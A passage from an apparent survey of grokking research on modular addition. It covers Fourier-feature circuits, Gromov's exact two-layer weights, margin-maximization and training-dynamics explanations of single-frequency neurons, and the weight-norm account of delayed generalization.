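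This is good evidence that networks with ordinary attention rely heavily on averages, but the two kinds of network are not identical. Even the small difference between the transformers was statistically significant. The distance between them was 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, a measurement designed by Zhong and colleagues, although individual networks of the two kinds sometimes overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few neurons in the ordinary transformers that responded directly to waves in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. That fits the original network of Nanda and colleagues, where some heads multiplied and others did not.

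They found that first-layer neurons receive simple sums of waves, whereas Nanda and colleagues' formulas for neurons included products. Most of the apparent conflict probably arises because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs rather than their inputs. A ReLU creates products when it cuts off part of a sum of waves.

### What recurs and what varies

Networks whose neurons are each tuned to a single frequency are more common than networks that use only a few frequencies in total. McCracken and colleagues report that MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all the available frequencies, about half as many as the modulus. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and they do not know why. A theory of why each neuron becomes tuned to one frequency could therefore apply to both kinds of network, but a theory of why some networks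 use so few frequencies has to take the architecture into account.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-neuron pattern from modular addition to all finite groups. It proves that, in a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). Within that representation, the neuron's weights take the simplest possible form, which matches the projections of vectors that Wu and colleagues found in trained networks. But the network in the proof trains on every possible pair, so the result cannot explain a delay before generalization.

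Periodic features also appear in recurrent networks, which take their inputs one after another. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on modular addition use a sparse set of Fourier features.

Even the shape of the waves can vary. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* found nearly square input waves in its trained networks, but each neuron's output phase was still the sum of its two input phases. This relation largely held even when the training labels were too noisy for the networks to generalize. Idealized networks built from the phases of such failed networks reached 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 0.40 percent for the originals. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present. However, the researchers also gave the idealized networks clean waves, so the phases alone are not a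 working algorithm.

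## Exact weights for a two-layer network

Gromov's January 2023 paper on modular arithmetic gave the rule that a neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task and then checked whether training finds them, whereas Nanda and colleagues had started from a trained transformer and worked out what it computes.

Each of the network's N hidden neurons has one weight for every value of a and one for every value of b. The neuron adds its weights for the given a and b and squares the sum. An output layer turns the N squares into p scores, one for each possible answer. The loss is the squared distance between these scores and the one-hot vector for the correct answer. In the main experiments, Gromov used plain gradient descent on all the training pairs at once, with no momentum, weight decay or other regularization.

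### Squaring the sum of two cosines

Each neuron has one frequency k, with $w = 2\pi k/p$, and three phases. Its weights for the inputs a and b and for an answer c are

$$\cos(wa + \varphi_1), \qquad \cos(wb + \varphi_2), \qquad \cos(wc + \varphi_3).$$

With $A = wa + \varphi_1$ and $B = wb + \varphi_2$, the neuron's activation is

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

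The term $\cos(A+B)$ is a wave in a + b, so squaring performs the multiplication that the transformer divided between attention and its ReLU neurons. The other terms are unwanted. The output layer multiplies everything by $\cos(wc + \varphi_3)$, and each product of two cosines splits into two waves, which makes nine in all. Gromov then requires that

$$\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3,$$

which leaves the nine waves with the following phases:

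| Wave in | Strength | Remaining phase |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | 0 |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | $2\varphi_1 + 2\varphi_2$ |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | $-2\varphi_2$ |
| a − b + c | 1/2 | $2\varphi_1$ |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$ |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | $3\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | $\varphi_2 - \varphi_1$ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | $\varphi_1 + 3\varphi_2$ |
| c | 1 | $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ |

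For the correct answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, so the wave in the top row is at its peak in every neuron, whatever the neuron's frequency. The N neurons contribute N/2 in total. For a wrong answer, the wave's value depends on the neuron's frequency. If all frequencies are equally common, the contributions largely cancel, as they did for 5 + 4 modulo 7 when all three frequencies were added.

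The other eight waves still depend on $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, which Gromov draws at random for each neuron, so they partly cancel when summed over neurons. Given the strengths in the table, their sum is typically about $\sqrt{N}$, compared with N/2 for the correct answer. With 100 neurons that is 10 against 50, and with 10,000 it is 100 against 5,000. Widening the network therefore improves accuracy by adding more copies of the same frequencies with different phases, not new features. Gromov found that the same weights also work with ReLU and other activation functions, though only in wider networks.

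Carefully chosen phases work much better than random ones. For each frequency, let $\varphi_1$ be 0, 120 or 240 degrees, and pair each value with two choices of $\varphi_2$, one equal to $\varphi_1$ and one 180 degrees from it. These six neurons cancel all eight unwanted waves exactly. With 18 such neurons, a network for addition modulo 7 gives the correct answer a score of 9 and every wrong answer −1.5. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) derived this solution and related ones algebraically. Four neurons are enough for most frequencies if other neurons offset what those four leave over.

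The phase condition alone does not guarantee cancellation. If a network uses the same weights for both inputs, then $\varphi_1 = \varphi_2$, and the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c also lose their remaining phases. These waves add up at the answers 2a and 2b, which explains the smaller peaks that *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes.

### Grokking without regularization

In one run, Gromov's network was trained on 49 percent of the pairs and fitted them long before it generalized. Held-out loss peaked just before held-out accuracy began to rise. Momentum, weight decay, dropout and adaptive optimizers generally helped the network generalize sooner and from less data, but it could generalize without any of them.

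This rules out regularization as a general requirement, though the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which had a different architecture, loss and optimizer, may still have needed it. The transformer's weights shrank as it moved towards generalization, whereas the weights in Gromov's network began to grow when generalization began. That growth is hard to reconcile with a theory in which grokking is always a move towards smaller weights.

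Gromov explained the delay as a late start to feature learning. Gromov also wrote that infinitely wide networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, another name for lazy training, do not learn features and "do not exhibit grokking, at least on the tasks that involve modular functions". Gromov gave no experimental evidence for this claim, but it is an early statement of half of the later lazy-to-rich account. The other half is that an ordinary network begins in the lazy regime and later leaves it, which is close to Gromov's explanation of the delay.

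### Whether training finds these weights

Gromov compared trained networks with the handwritten solution in three ways and found evidence that training reaches the same kind of solution. The trained weights were periodic, and the values of $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3$ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The trained network's scores also had the predicted wave in a + b − c, and were cleaner than the scores from the handwritten weights, which contained faint traces of the waves in 2a − c, 2b − c and a − b − c. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the handwritten solution did. Gromov attributes this to training adjusting the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they would with random phases.

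Gromov tracked training with the inverse participation ratio, a measure from physics. It is calculated for each neuron by taking the Fourier transform of its input weights, scaling the squared strengths to add up to 1, and summing the squares of the results. The ratio is 1 if a single wave has all the strength and 1/n if n waves share it equally. Its average over neurons rose slowly from the beginning of training and sped up around the time of grokking. It kept rising quickly after held-out accuracy reached 100 percent, and levelled off somewhat below the value for the exact solution. Like the restricted loss, this measure shows progress before the jump, but unlike that loss, it can be calculated during training.

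In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the same architecture. They write in a footnote that Gromov claims gradient descent finds this solution, but that this "did not seem to be the case in our experience". The footnote gives no measurements, so it is unclear whether their weights were not periodic, had the wrong phases or differed in some other way.

The experiments Mohamadi and colleagues reported were not replications. In some, the network received triples (a, b, c) and judged whether c was the correct answer. It trained on a small share of the triples, about 6 percent if p were 97, with a small penalty on the largest weight. This penalty might favour square waves over cosines, because a square wave contains 27 percent more of its main frequency than a cosine of the same height. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* found nearly square waves in its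 ReLU networks. But the penalty cannot be the whole explanation if the footnote also covers their other experiments, which used cross-entropy and a negligible penalty.

Tian's experiments are the strongest evidence for Gromov's position. Tian used the same kind of network and squared loss as Gromov, but with the Adam optimizer, slight weight decay and 90 percent of the pairs as training data. For moduli of 23, 71 and 127, Tian grouped the trained neurons by frequency and compared each group with the exact constructions. About 95 percent of the groups matched a four-neuron or six-neuron solution with very little error. Both constructions satisfy Gromov's phase condition, although their phases are far from random.

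*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also found that neurons trained with plain gradient descent group by frequency and spread out their phases. However, the network trained on all pairs, and its inputs were built from three cosine waves, so those frequencies already stood out in the data.

Some evidence conflicts with this. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained similar networks with cross-entropy, Adam and weight decay. With modulus 27, the network generalized even though some neurons had nearly sinusoidal weights and others had no visible period. The irregular neurons may not matter much. Some output weights shrank almost to zero long after grokking, with no loss of accuracy, but Salah and Yevick do not report removing the irregular neurons to test whether they matter.

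The dispute is partly about whether "this solution" means cosines with independent random phases or single-frequency neurons that satisfy the phase condition. Gromov's own trained networks do not have independent random phases, as the paper acknowledges. Tian's results show that training can find neurons that satisfy the phase condition, at least with Adam, but how often plain gradient descent finds them is an open question. As Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) point out in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Gromov supports convergence with experiments but does not prove it. Later proofs explain why such weights arise, but under particular assumptions about the loss, the data or the starting weights.

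A fairly small experiment could settle most of this. Researchers could train the same network in both set-ups, with the same modulus and several random seeds, and continue well past grokking. They could then replace each neuron's weights with the closest cosines that satisfy the phase condition and measure accuracy on all pairs. If accuracy stayed near 100 percent in Gromov's set-up but fell in the other, they could change the loss, the penalty and the data one at a time to find which caused the difference.

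### Whether the construction needed the circuit

Gromov knew about the circuit, and the paper's introduction cites Nanda and Lieberum's 2022 blog post as arguing that the transformer's algorithm "can be reverse-engineered and is human-interpretable". We therefore cannot treat the exact weights as an independent discovery, although we can treat the parallelogram theory of Liu and colleagues as one.

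But the derivation uses nothing from the transformer, and the task alone is enough to motivate the waves. The one-hot vector for the answer is the cyclic convolution of the one-hot vectors for a and b, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and adds together the products whose positions have the same sum modulo p. By the convolution theorem, a Fourier transform turns this operation into ordinary multiplication at each frequency. Yarotsky and colleagues rewrite the whole training problem this way, so that each frequency of the answer depends only on the same frequency of the two inputs. Someone who knew this theorem could reasonably have tried cosine weights and squared neurons for addition modulo p without having seen a trained network.

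Gromov's solution also uses all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer used only five, which is the most surprising property of the original circuit. The phase condition comes from the algebra of squaring two cosines, which the transformer does not do.

A network doesn't have to use waves to do this task. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, constructed weights that fit every pair in the same kind of network without concentrating on a few frequencies. Tian constructed another solution, which memorizes the whole table with $p^2$ neurons. So although the convolution theorem shows that waves would work, we can only learn whether training uses them by examining trained networks, as both the post and Gromov's experiments did. The circuit may well have helped Gromov decide where to look, but he didn't use it as a premise in the derivation.

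For a proof about generalization, Mohamadi and colleagues needed weights that make a network perform modular addition perfectly. They credit both Gromov's construction and the results of Nanda and colleagues as inspiration for their own construction.

### Longer sums, polynomials and sine neurons

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the weights to sums of any fixed number of terms. With S terms, each neuron raises its total to the power S instead of squaring it, and its output phase is the sum of all S input phases. The number of unwanted waves grows exponentially with S, and so does the width needed to make their effect negligible. Trained networks learned similar periodic weights, including one with 5,000 neurons that added four numbers modulo 11.

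The paper also supplies a solution for multiplication, which Gromov had not found. This solution applies the addition weights to the numbers' exponents and handles zero separately. Combining the two solutions gives a network for any polynomial. One set of layers computes each term, a softmax turns the result into a nearly one-hot vector, and another set of layers adds the terms. A network built this way computed $2a^4b + a^2b^2 + 3ab^3$ modulo 97 with 100 percent accuracy, although networks do not learn that polynomial through ordinary training.

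Exact weights prove that a solution exists, but not that training will reach it. The paper conjectures that standard networks can learn polynomials of the form $h(g_1(a) + g_2(b))$, which apply a separate function to each input and then add the results before applying $h$. A network trained on half the pairs modulo 97 reached 100 percent held-out accuracy on $(4a + b^2)^3$, but only 2 percent when the researchers added the term $ab$ to the polynomial. Accuracy does not always fall so far. Subtracting $b$ from $(5a^3 + 2b^4)^2$ reduced it to 72 percent modulo 97 and to 3 percent modulo 23.

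The construction can be much smaller if each neuron applies a sine instead of a square or a ReLU. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that two sine neurons are enough to add any fixed number of terms. If s is the ordinary sum of the inputs, one neuron can compute $\sin(ws)$ and the other $\cos(ws)$, which is a sine shifted by a quarter turn. The output layer combines them into $\cos(w(s-c))$, the Clock's score at a single frequency, with no unwanted waves to cancel. If a bias term provides the shift, the same two neurons work for sums of every length.

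ReLU networks of the same design, without a bias, need at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons to add m terms, or 111 neurons for 1,000 terms modulo 7. In experiments, sine networks generalized from less data than ReLU networks. On sums much longer than those in training, sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate, while ReLU networks fell to chance. Huang and Li say that the reverse-engineered circuits inspired them to build periodicity into the network, though the two-neuron construction needs only a trigonometric identity.

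## Why training selects single-frequency neurons

Networks can add modulo p with or without cosine weights. Morwani and colleagues constructed an alternative with no preferred frequency, and proposed that training ends with cosines because they give the largest margin for a given weight size. Later papers track individual neurons through training to find out how each one settles on a single frequency. All these theories are meant to explain the cosine weights, and most have little bearing on the delay in generalization.

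### The largest margin for a given weight size

Morwani and colleagues studied the kind of network that Gromov had used, with one hidden layer and squared activations, but trained it with cross-entropy. A neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w adds $(u_a + v_b)^2 w_c$ to the score of answer c. Doubling all the weights multiplies every score by eight, so a network that answers every pair correctly can have any margin at all if its weights are large enough. The normalized margin removes this effect. It is the smallest margin over all pairs, after rescaling the weights θ to a total size of 1:

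$$\min_{(a,b)} \ \text{margin}\left(\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert};\, a, b\right).$$

The result depends on how we measure total size. Morwani and colleagues used the $L_{2,3}$ norm,

$$\lVert\theta\rVert_{2,3} = \left(\sum_i \left(\lVert u_i\rVert^2 + \lVert v_i\rVert^2 + \lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)^{3/2}\right)^{1/3},$$

which takes the ordinary length of each neuron's weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. The cube suits this network because a neuron's output also grows with the cube of its length. Eight identical neurons therefore have the same output, and the same norm, as one neuron twice as long.

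The theorem covers networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and assumes the data contain the full table of pairs. In every network with the largest possible normalized margin, each active neuron's three lists of weights are cosines with the same frequency and amplitude, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The proof has to get around the fact that a margin depends on the best wrong answer, which depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues first replace the best wrong answer with the average over wrong answers, and then average over all pairs. This average margin is a sum with one term per neuron, so they can optimize each neuron separately. After a Fourier transform, a neuron's term is

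$$\frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} U_k V_k W_k \cos(\alpha_k + \beta_k - \gamma_k),$$

where $U_k$, $V_k$ and $W_k$ are the strengths of frequency k in the three lists and $\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are its phases. Changing the phases doesn't change a neuron's length, so the best choice makes every cosine equal to 1, which is Gromov's phase condition.

That leaves a sum with one term per frequency, each the product of three strengths, under a limit on the total of the squared strengths. The sum is always largest when the neuron uses a single frequency. For example, if all three strengths are 1 at one frequency, the sum is 1. If the neuron splits the same total of squares evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the sum is only 0.71.

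The last step of the proof combines the neurons into a network. With eight suitable neurons for every frequency, all input pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers have the same score. The average margin then equals the smallest margin, which proves that this network attains the maximum. Any other network with the maximum margin must also give all wrong answers the same score. A list of scores with one high value and all others equal contains every frequency in equal strength. Since each neuron supplies only one frequency, the network must include neurons for every frequency.

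In experiments modulo 71 with 500 neurons, a network trained with a small $L_{2,3}$ penalty approached the theoretical maximum, and almost all the strength in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which the theorem does not cover, typically about 90 percent of the strength was at one frequency. In both cases, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

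### An endpoint without a timetable

To connect margins with training, Morwani and colleagues use a 2019 theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues. The theorem shows that as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the normalized margin of the weights that minimize the penalized loss approaches its maximum. It doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the minimum of the loss, or how many steps that would take. Progress towards the maximum margin can be slow. In the experiments modulo 71, the gradients became so small that the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.05 to 51.2 during the first 10,000 steps.

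They also write that lower-margin solutions "are not reached by training", which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves. Their alternative network stores the table with two neurons per pair. Even with its weights balanced as well as possible, its normalized margin modulo 71 is about a sixth of the maximum. This gap is a good reason to expect a weight penalty to favour waves eventually, but a network could still stay near a small-margin solution for a long time, and grokking networks evidently do something like this.

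The proof is also limited because it averages over the full table of pairs, leaving no held-out pairs on which generalization could come late.

### Competition inside a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyses the course of training instead of its endpoint. In the main experiments, the researchers trained 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs modulo 23, using cross-entropy and AdamW. Each neuron applied the same weights to both inputs, so it had a single input phase φ. After training, its output phase was 2φ, as Yip and colleagues had also found. All 11 frequencies were present, different neurons had weights of about the same size, and the phases at each frequency were spread evenly around the circle.

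The even spread of phases matters for the same reason as in Gromov's construction. With squared activations, the unwanted waves that depend on φ contain 2φ or 4φ, and they cancel across the neurons of a frequency when the phases are balanced. Smaller peaks remain at 2a and 2b, but when all frequencies contribute equally, they rise only half as far above the other scores as the correct answer's score does.

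A test of this restricted the range of phases φ in 128 idealized neurons. With phases from 0 to 0.4π, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing. With phases from the full circle, it was $7.4 \times 10^{-15}$. A range of 1.2π gave a lower loss than 1.6π, presumably because a wider range of φ doesn't always balance 2φ and 4φ better.

Another test replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but fell to about 4 percent with $x$ or $x^3$, which is chance level for 23 possible answers. A ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and the $x$ term cancels when the phases are balanced, so the network depends on the $|x|$ term, which treats positive and negative inputs alike.

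To explain how a neuron acquires its frequency, the paper turns to squared activations and very small initial weights. At first the network then gives all answers nearly the same probability, and neurons hardly affect one another's gradients. Each frequency within a neuron also develops separately. Let r be its strength in the input weights, s its strength in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ its phase error, where ψ is the output phase. Up to a small error, gradient descent in continuous time gives

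$$\frac{dr}{dt} = 2p\,rs\cos D, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = p\,r^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -p\left(4s + \frac{r^2}{s}\right)\sin D.$$

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the separate equations for the two phases give a plus, as does a table in its appendix.)

The third equation drives the phase error towards zero. While the error is more than 90 degrees, cos D is negative and the frequency shrinks. Once the error drops below 90 degrees, the frequency grows. The phases align early because the equations keep $r^2 s \sin D$ constant. If r and s start out equal, then by the time s has doubled, sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its initial value, so even an initial error of 90 degrees has shrunk to about 4 degrees.

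With the phases aligned and r settled at about $\sqrt{2}\,s$, the second equation becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} \approx 2p\,s^2.$$

The relative growth rate is proportional to s, so a small lead widens fast. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are aligned and one is 20 percent stronger. When the stronger one has grown tenfold, it is three times as strong as the other, and after hundredfold growth, 21 times as strong. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random initial weights largely determine which frequency a neuron ends up with. A frequency does best if it starts strong and with a small phase error.

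The proof covers only part of this. It assumes that all frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, and shows that the one with the smallest phase error then dominates with high probability. The effect of initial strength has been shown only in simulations, although the equations make it very plausible.

This account fits well with margin maximization. While the weights are small, reducing the cross-entropy is nearly the same as increasing the average margin, which is the quantity used in the first step of Morwani and colleagues' proof. The product of three strengths that makes single-frequency neurons optimal at the end of training therefore also makes them emerge at the start.

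Squared activations simplify the theory but train badly, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. ReLU neurons train more reliably, but one that starts with a single frequency develops weak waves at three and five times that frequency in its input weights, and at two and three times in its output weights. These extra waves may explain the weaker second wave that Yip and colleagues found at twice each neuron's main frequency.

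### Three stages of grokking modulo 23

To delay generalization, the researchers trained on 75 percent of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. They divided the run into three stages.

| Stage | Main influence | Size of the weights | Held-out performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization (to about step 2,200) | Training loss | Grows quickly | About 70% accuracy, high loss |
| First generalization stage (to about step 10,000) | Training loss and weight decay | Still grows | Loss falls sharply |
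| Second generalization stage | Weight decay | Shrinks | Accuracy slowly approaches 100% |

The 70 percent accuracy in the first stage reflects memorization rather than generalization. Because this network treats (a, b) and (b, a) identically, it gets a held-out pair right whenever it has memorized the mirror image, which should happen about 72 percent of the time with 75 percent of the pairs in training. It got every other held-out pair wrong. By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, but its accuracy on the remaining training pairs had dropped to zero. It learned those later.

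Each neuron already had a leading frequency by the end of memorization, mixed with weaker ones. In the next stage, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others. Nanda and colleagues described a similar sequence, but in their transformer the sum of squared weights fell while the circuit was forming. Here the weights were still growing during most of the drop in held-out loss.

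This account of the stages is weaker than the analysis of how frequencies emerge. The growth equations assume a full table, tiny weights and no weight decay, so the stages do not follow from them. The researchers inferred the stages from measurements of one set-up, including each neuron's frequency sparsity and phase error. The set-up is also so small that a random split would hold out only about 37 of the 529 pairs with no mirror image in training, and generalization could be delayed only on those pairs.

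### Learning one frequency after another

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* treats the frequencies within a neuron as evolving in parallel. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes a case in which the network as a whole learns frequencies in sequence. It also assumes very small initial weights, and divides neurons into active ones and dormant ones, which still have a negligible effect on the output. Dormant neurons slowly turn towards the direction that best reduces the remaining error, as measured by a quantity the paper calls utility. When a dormant neuron grows large enough to affect the output, it becomes active, and the active neurons together quickly reduce the loss. The loss curve therefore alternates between plateaus and rapid drops.

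For modular addition, the paper replaces one-hot inputs with shifted copies of an arbitrary list of p numbers, in which some frequencies may be stronger than others. A neuron's utility is again a sum of products of three strengths, but each product is now weighted by the cube of its frequency's strength in the input. The neurons that maximize this utility are single cosines at the strongest frequency. Once at least six neurons have learned that frequency, it no longer contributes to the utility, and the next group learns the second strongest.

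The researchers illustrated this with a network of 18 neurons working modulo 20 and an input made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order. The estimated waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the strength, so a wave half as strong takes eight times as long, other things being equal.

The order of the frequencies depends on differences in their strength in the input. In a one-hot vector all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory does not predict which comes first. Its plateaus also differ from the delay in grokking, because the training loss itself is flat and high during them and the network trains on the full table.

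*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) comes closer to explaining the delay, because part of its theory covers incomplete addition tables. The theory describes three stages of training in two-layer networks with squared loss. In the first, which is lazy in the sense of the general theory, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. The gradient reaching the hidden layer is mostly noise at first. After the output layer has fitted the data, the gradient contains useful information about the answers, but its size is roughly proportional to the weight decay. In runs modulo 71 with 40 percent of the pairs, the network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

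In the second stage, each neuron learns independently. Let $S_c$ be a neuron's total activation over all the pairs with answer c, and $\bar{S}$ the average of these totals. On the full table, the neuron's weights change so as to increase the energy

$$E = \frac12\sum_c (S_c - \bar{S})^2,$$

which is large if the neuron responds more to some answers than to others. Tian proves that with squared activations and an odd modulus, every local maximum of this energy under a fixed weight size is a single frequency. All of these maxima are equally high, so each neuron settles on whichever one its starting point leads to.

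Neurons interact in the third stage. Those with similar activations push each other apart. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy changes so that its only local maxima are at the frequencies it hasn't learned.

The single-frequency maxima remain on an incomplete table if the number of random training pairs is at least of the order of p log p. The required share of the table therefore falls as log p / p. Tian's experiments, with 20 seeds per setting, followed this trend closely, although the theory does not determine the constant factor. This result predicts when a network can generalize, which margin maximization and the growth equations do not.

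Scarce data can also change which maximum is highest. With 20 percent of the pairs modulo 127, networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned waves, while a rate of 0.005 produced memorizing neurons with much higher energy, so the waves were not the best solution by the theory's measure. Tian explains that small steps kept the network near the lower, generalizing maximum, while large steps carried it away.

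### Five frequencies or all of them

Morwani and colleagues proved that the best network uses every frequency, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained used 5 of the 56. The two networks differ in several ways.

| Network | Loss | Penalty on weights | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer modulo 113, trained embedding | Cross-entropy | Weight decay | 5 of 56 |
| One hidden layer modulo 71, squared activations | Cross-entropy | $L_{2,3}$ | All 35 |
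| One hidden layer modulo 71, ReLU | Cross-entropy | Squared weights | Spread almost evenly over the 35 |
| One hidden layer modulo 23, ReLU | Cross-entropy | AdamW, decay not given | All 11 |

A lack of neurons is not the reason. For p = 113 the theorem requires 448, and the transformer had 512.

The loss function explains part of the contrast with Tian's theory. Under squared loss, a network has to reproduce the one-hot answer exactly, and a one-hot vector contains every frequency, so a missing frequency always leaves an error. With cross-entropy, a few frequencies are enough to give the correct answer a probability near 1. But the other networks in the table were also trained with cross-entropy, and they still used all their frequencies.

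The penalty is a more promising explanation. For the same total strength, five frequencies modulo 113 give less than half the margin of all 56, so they need about 2.1 times the strength to match it. Under the $L_{2,3}$ norm, the penalty grows in proportion to total strength however many neurons share it, so using all the frequencies gives a lower penalty for the same margin. Ordinary weight decay penalizes squared weights. With squared activations, doubling the length of a neuron's weight vector multiplies its contribution by eight but its penalty by only four, which favours a few large neurons. If each frequency needs the same number of equally large neurons, five frequencies reach the same margin as all 56 with a sum of squared weights about 27 percent lower.

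For ReLU neurons in a single hidden layer, the output and the weight penalty both grow with the square of the norm of a neuron's weights. Having few neurons is therefore no longer an advantage, and using all the frequencies again gives a smaller penalty. This agrees with the even spread of frequencies that Morwani and colleagues found in their ReLU network. In the transformer, a signal passes through an embedding and attention before it reaches the neurons, so its strength depends on a product of more than two sets of weights, and weight decay may again favour a few frequencies. The exact figures do not apply to the transformer, because its neurons share these earlier layers.

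McCracken and colleagues found that a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, which also supports this. A shared embedding could reduce the number for another reason too. With one-hot inputs, each neuron's frequency depends on its own random initialization, so hundreds of neurons will almost certainly cover all the frequencies. If the neurons share an embedding, a frequency that becomes strong there has an advantage in all of them. *Alternating Gradient Flows* finds a cubic dependence on input strength, which suggests that this advantage could be large, although that theory keeps the inputs fixed.

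The training data may also contribute, since the transformer trained on only 30 percent of the pairs and the theorem assumes all of them. To separate these causes, researchers could start with Morwani and colleagues' network and make three changes in turn, counting the frequencies after each. They would first replace the $L_{2,3}$ penalty with ordinary weight decay, then add a trainable embedding, and finally remove training pairs.

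A similar mismatch occurs for permutations of five objects. Morwani and colleagues prove that a network with the largest margin uses all six nontrivial irreducible representations, but Chughtai and colleagues' network used two of them for most of its output. In this case the number of neurons may well explain the mismatch, because the theorem requires 1,190 and that network had 128.

### What the task's symmetry already implies

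Adding 1 to both a and c, or to both b and c, keeps the equation a + b = c true modulo p. Averages over the full table have the same symmetry, so they split into a separate term for each frequency. Like Gromov's weights, this result can be derived without a trained network.

Neurons become single-frequency because of the way the network multiplies weights together, an effect that can also be derived on paper from the architecture. The symmetry alone doesn't produce it. Among the pairs with a given answer, every number appears exactly once as a and once as b, so a neuron without a nonlinearity has the same total activation for every answer, and Tian's energy is zero.

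Morwani and colleagues, Tian and *Alternating Gradient Flows* therefore do not need to assume the circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* depends more on interpretability. Its main theorems about phase alignment assume that each neuron starts with a single frequency, and its explanation of how the neurons cancel noise assumes doubled phases, balanced phases and equal sizes. The researchers had observed these last three properties in their own two-layer networks, so they did not need the transformer's circuit for them.

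These theories depend most clearly on the circuit as the thing to explain. Morwani and colleagues begin with the "striking observations" of Nanda and colleagues, and ask why networks prefer Fourier-based circuits to others that would work equally well. Gromov's periodic weights could have prompted the same question. It would have been harder to learn from other work that the transformer uses a small set of key frequencies, because neither the symmetry nor Gromov's solution suggests it. None of these theories yet explains why the set is small.

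## Weight norm and the competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits

Theories of why neurons settle on single frequencies mostly don't explain why generalization is delayed. Other theories try to explain the delay by the overall size of a network's weights, usually measured by the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed that networks generalize late because their weights are too large when they fit the training data, and weight decay takes time to shrink them.

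### A favourable range of weight norms

To isolate the effect of weight size, the researchers fixed a network's weight norm, minimized the training loss at that norm, and then measured the loss on training and held-out data. They repeated this for many norms. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high for very small weights, then drops to almost zero and stays there. The held-out loss is U-shaped and is lowest in a middle range of norms, which they call the Goldilocks zone.

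A network that starts above this zone soon finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The loss gradient then almost vanishes, and only weight decay still moves the network. If decay shrinks the norm from $w_0$ at rate γ, the norm reaches the zone, at $w_c$, after a time

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma},$$

so halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

In one test, a student network learned to imitate a randomly initialized teacher network of the same design from 100 examples. When its initial weights were half the usual size, the student generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. When they were twice the usual size, it generalized only with weight decay, and the time this took was inversely proportional to the decay's strength, while the time to fit the training data stayed the same. Large initial weights also delayed generalization on handwritten digits, film reviews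 and molecules, though the researchers had to reduce the training data as well. The molecule runs used no weight decay, so something else must have regularized them.

Modular addition does not need this enlargement. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark suggest that the favourable norm depends on how the network has arranged the numbers. With a good arrangement, the later layers have to classify only about $p$ distinct sums, but with a random one they have about $p^2$ separate pairs to classify, which takes larger weights. Ordinary initial weights are therefore too large for the good arrangement. This argument builds on the earlier parallelogram theory and does not involve waves.

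They tested this on the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Its weight norm rose during memorization and fell below its initial value as the network generalized. Holding the norm at 0.8 times its initial value throughout training almost eliminated the delay before generalization.

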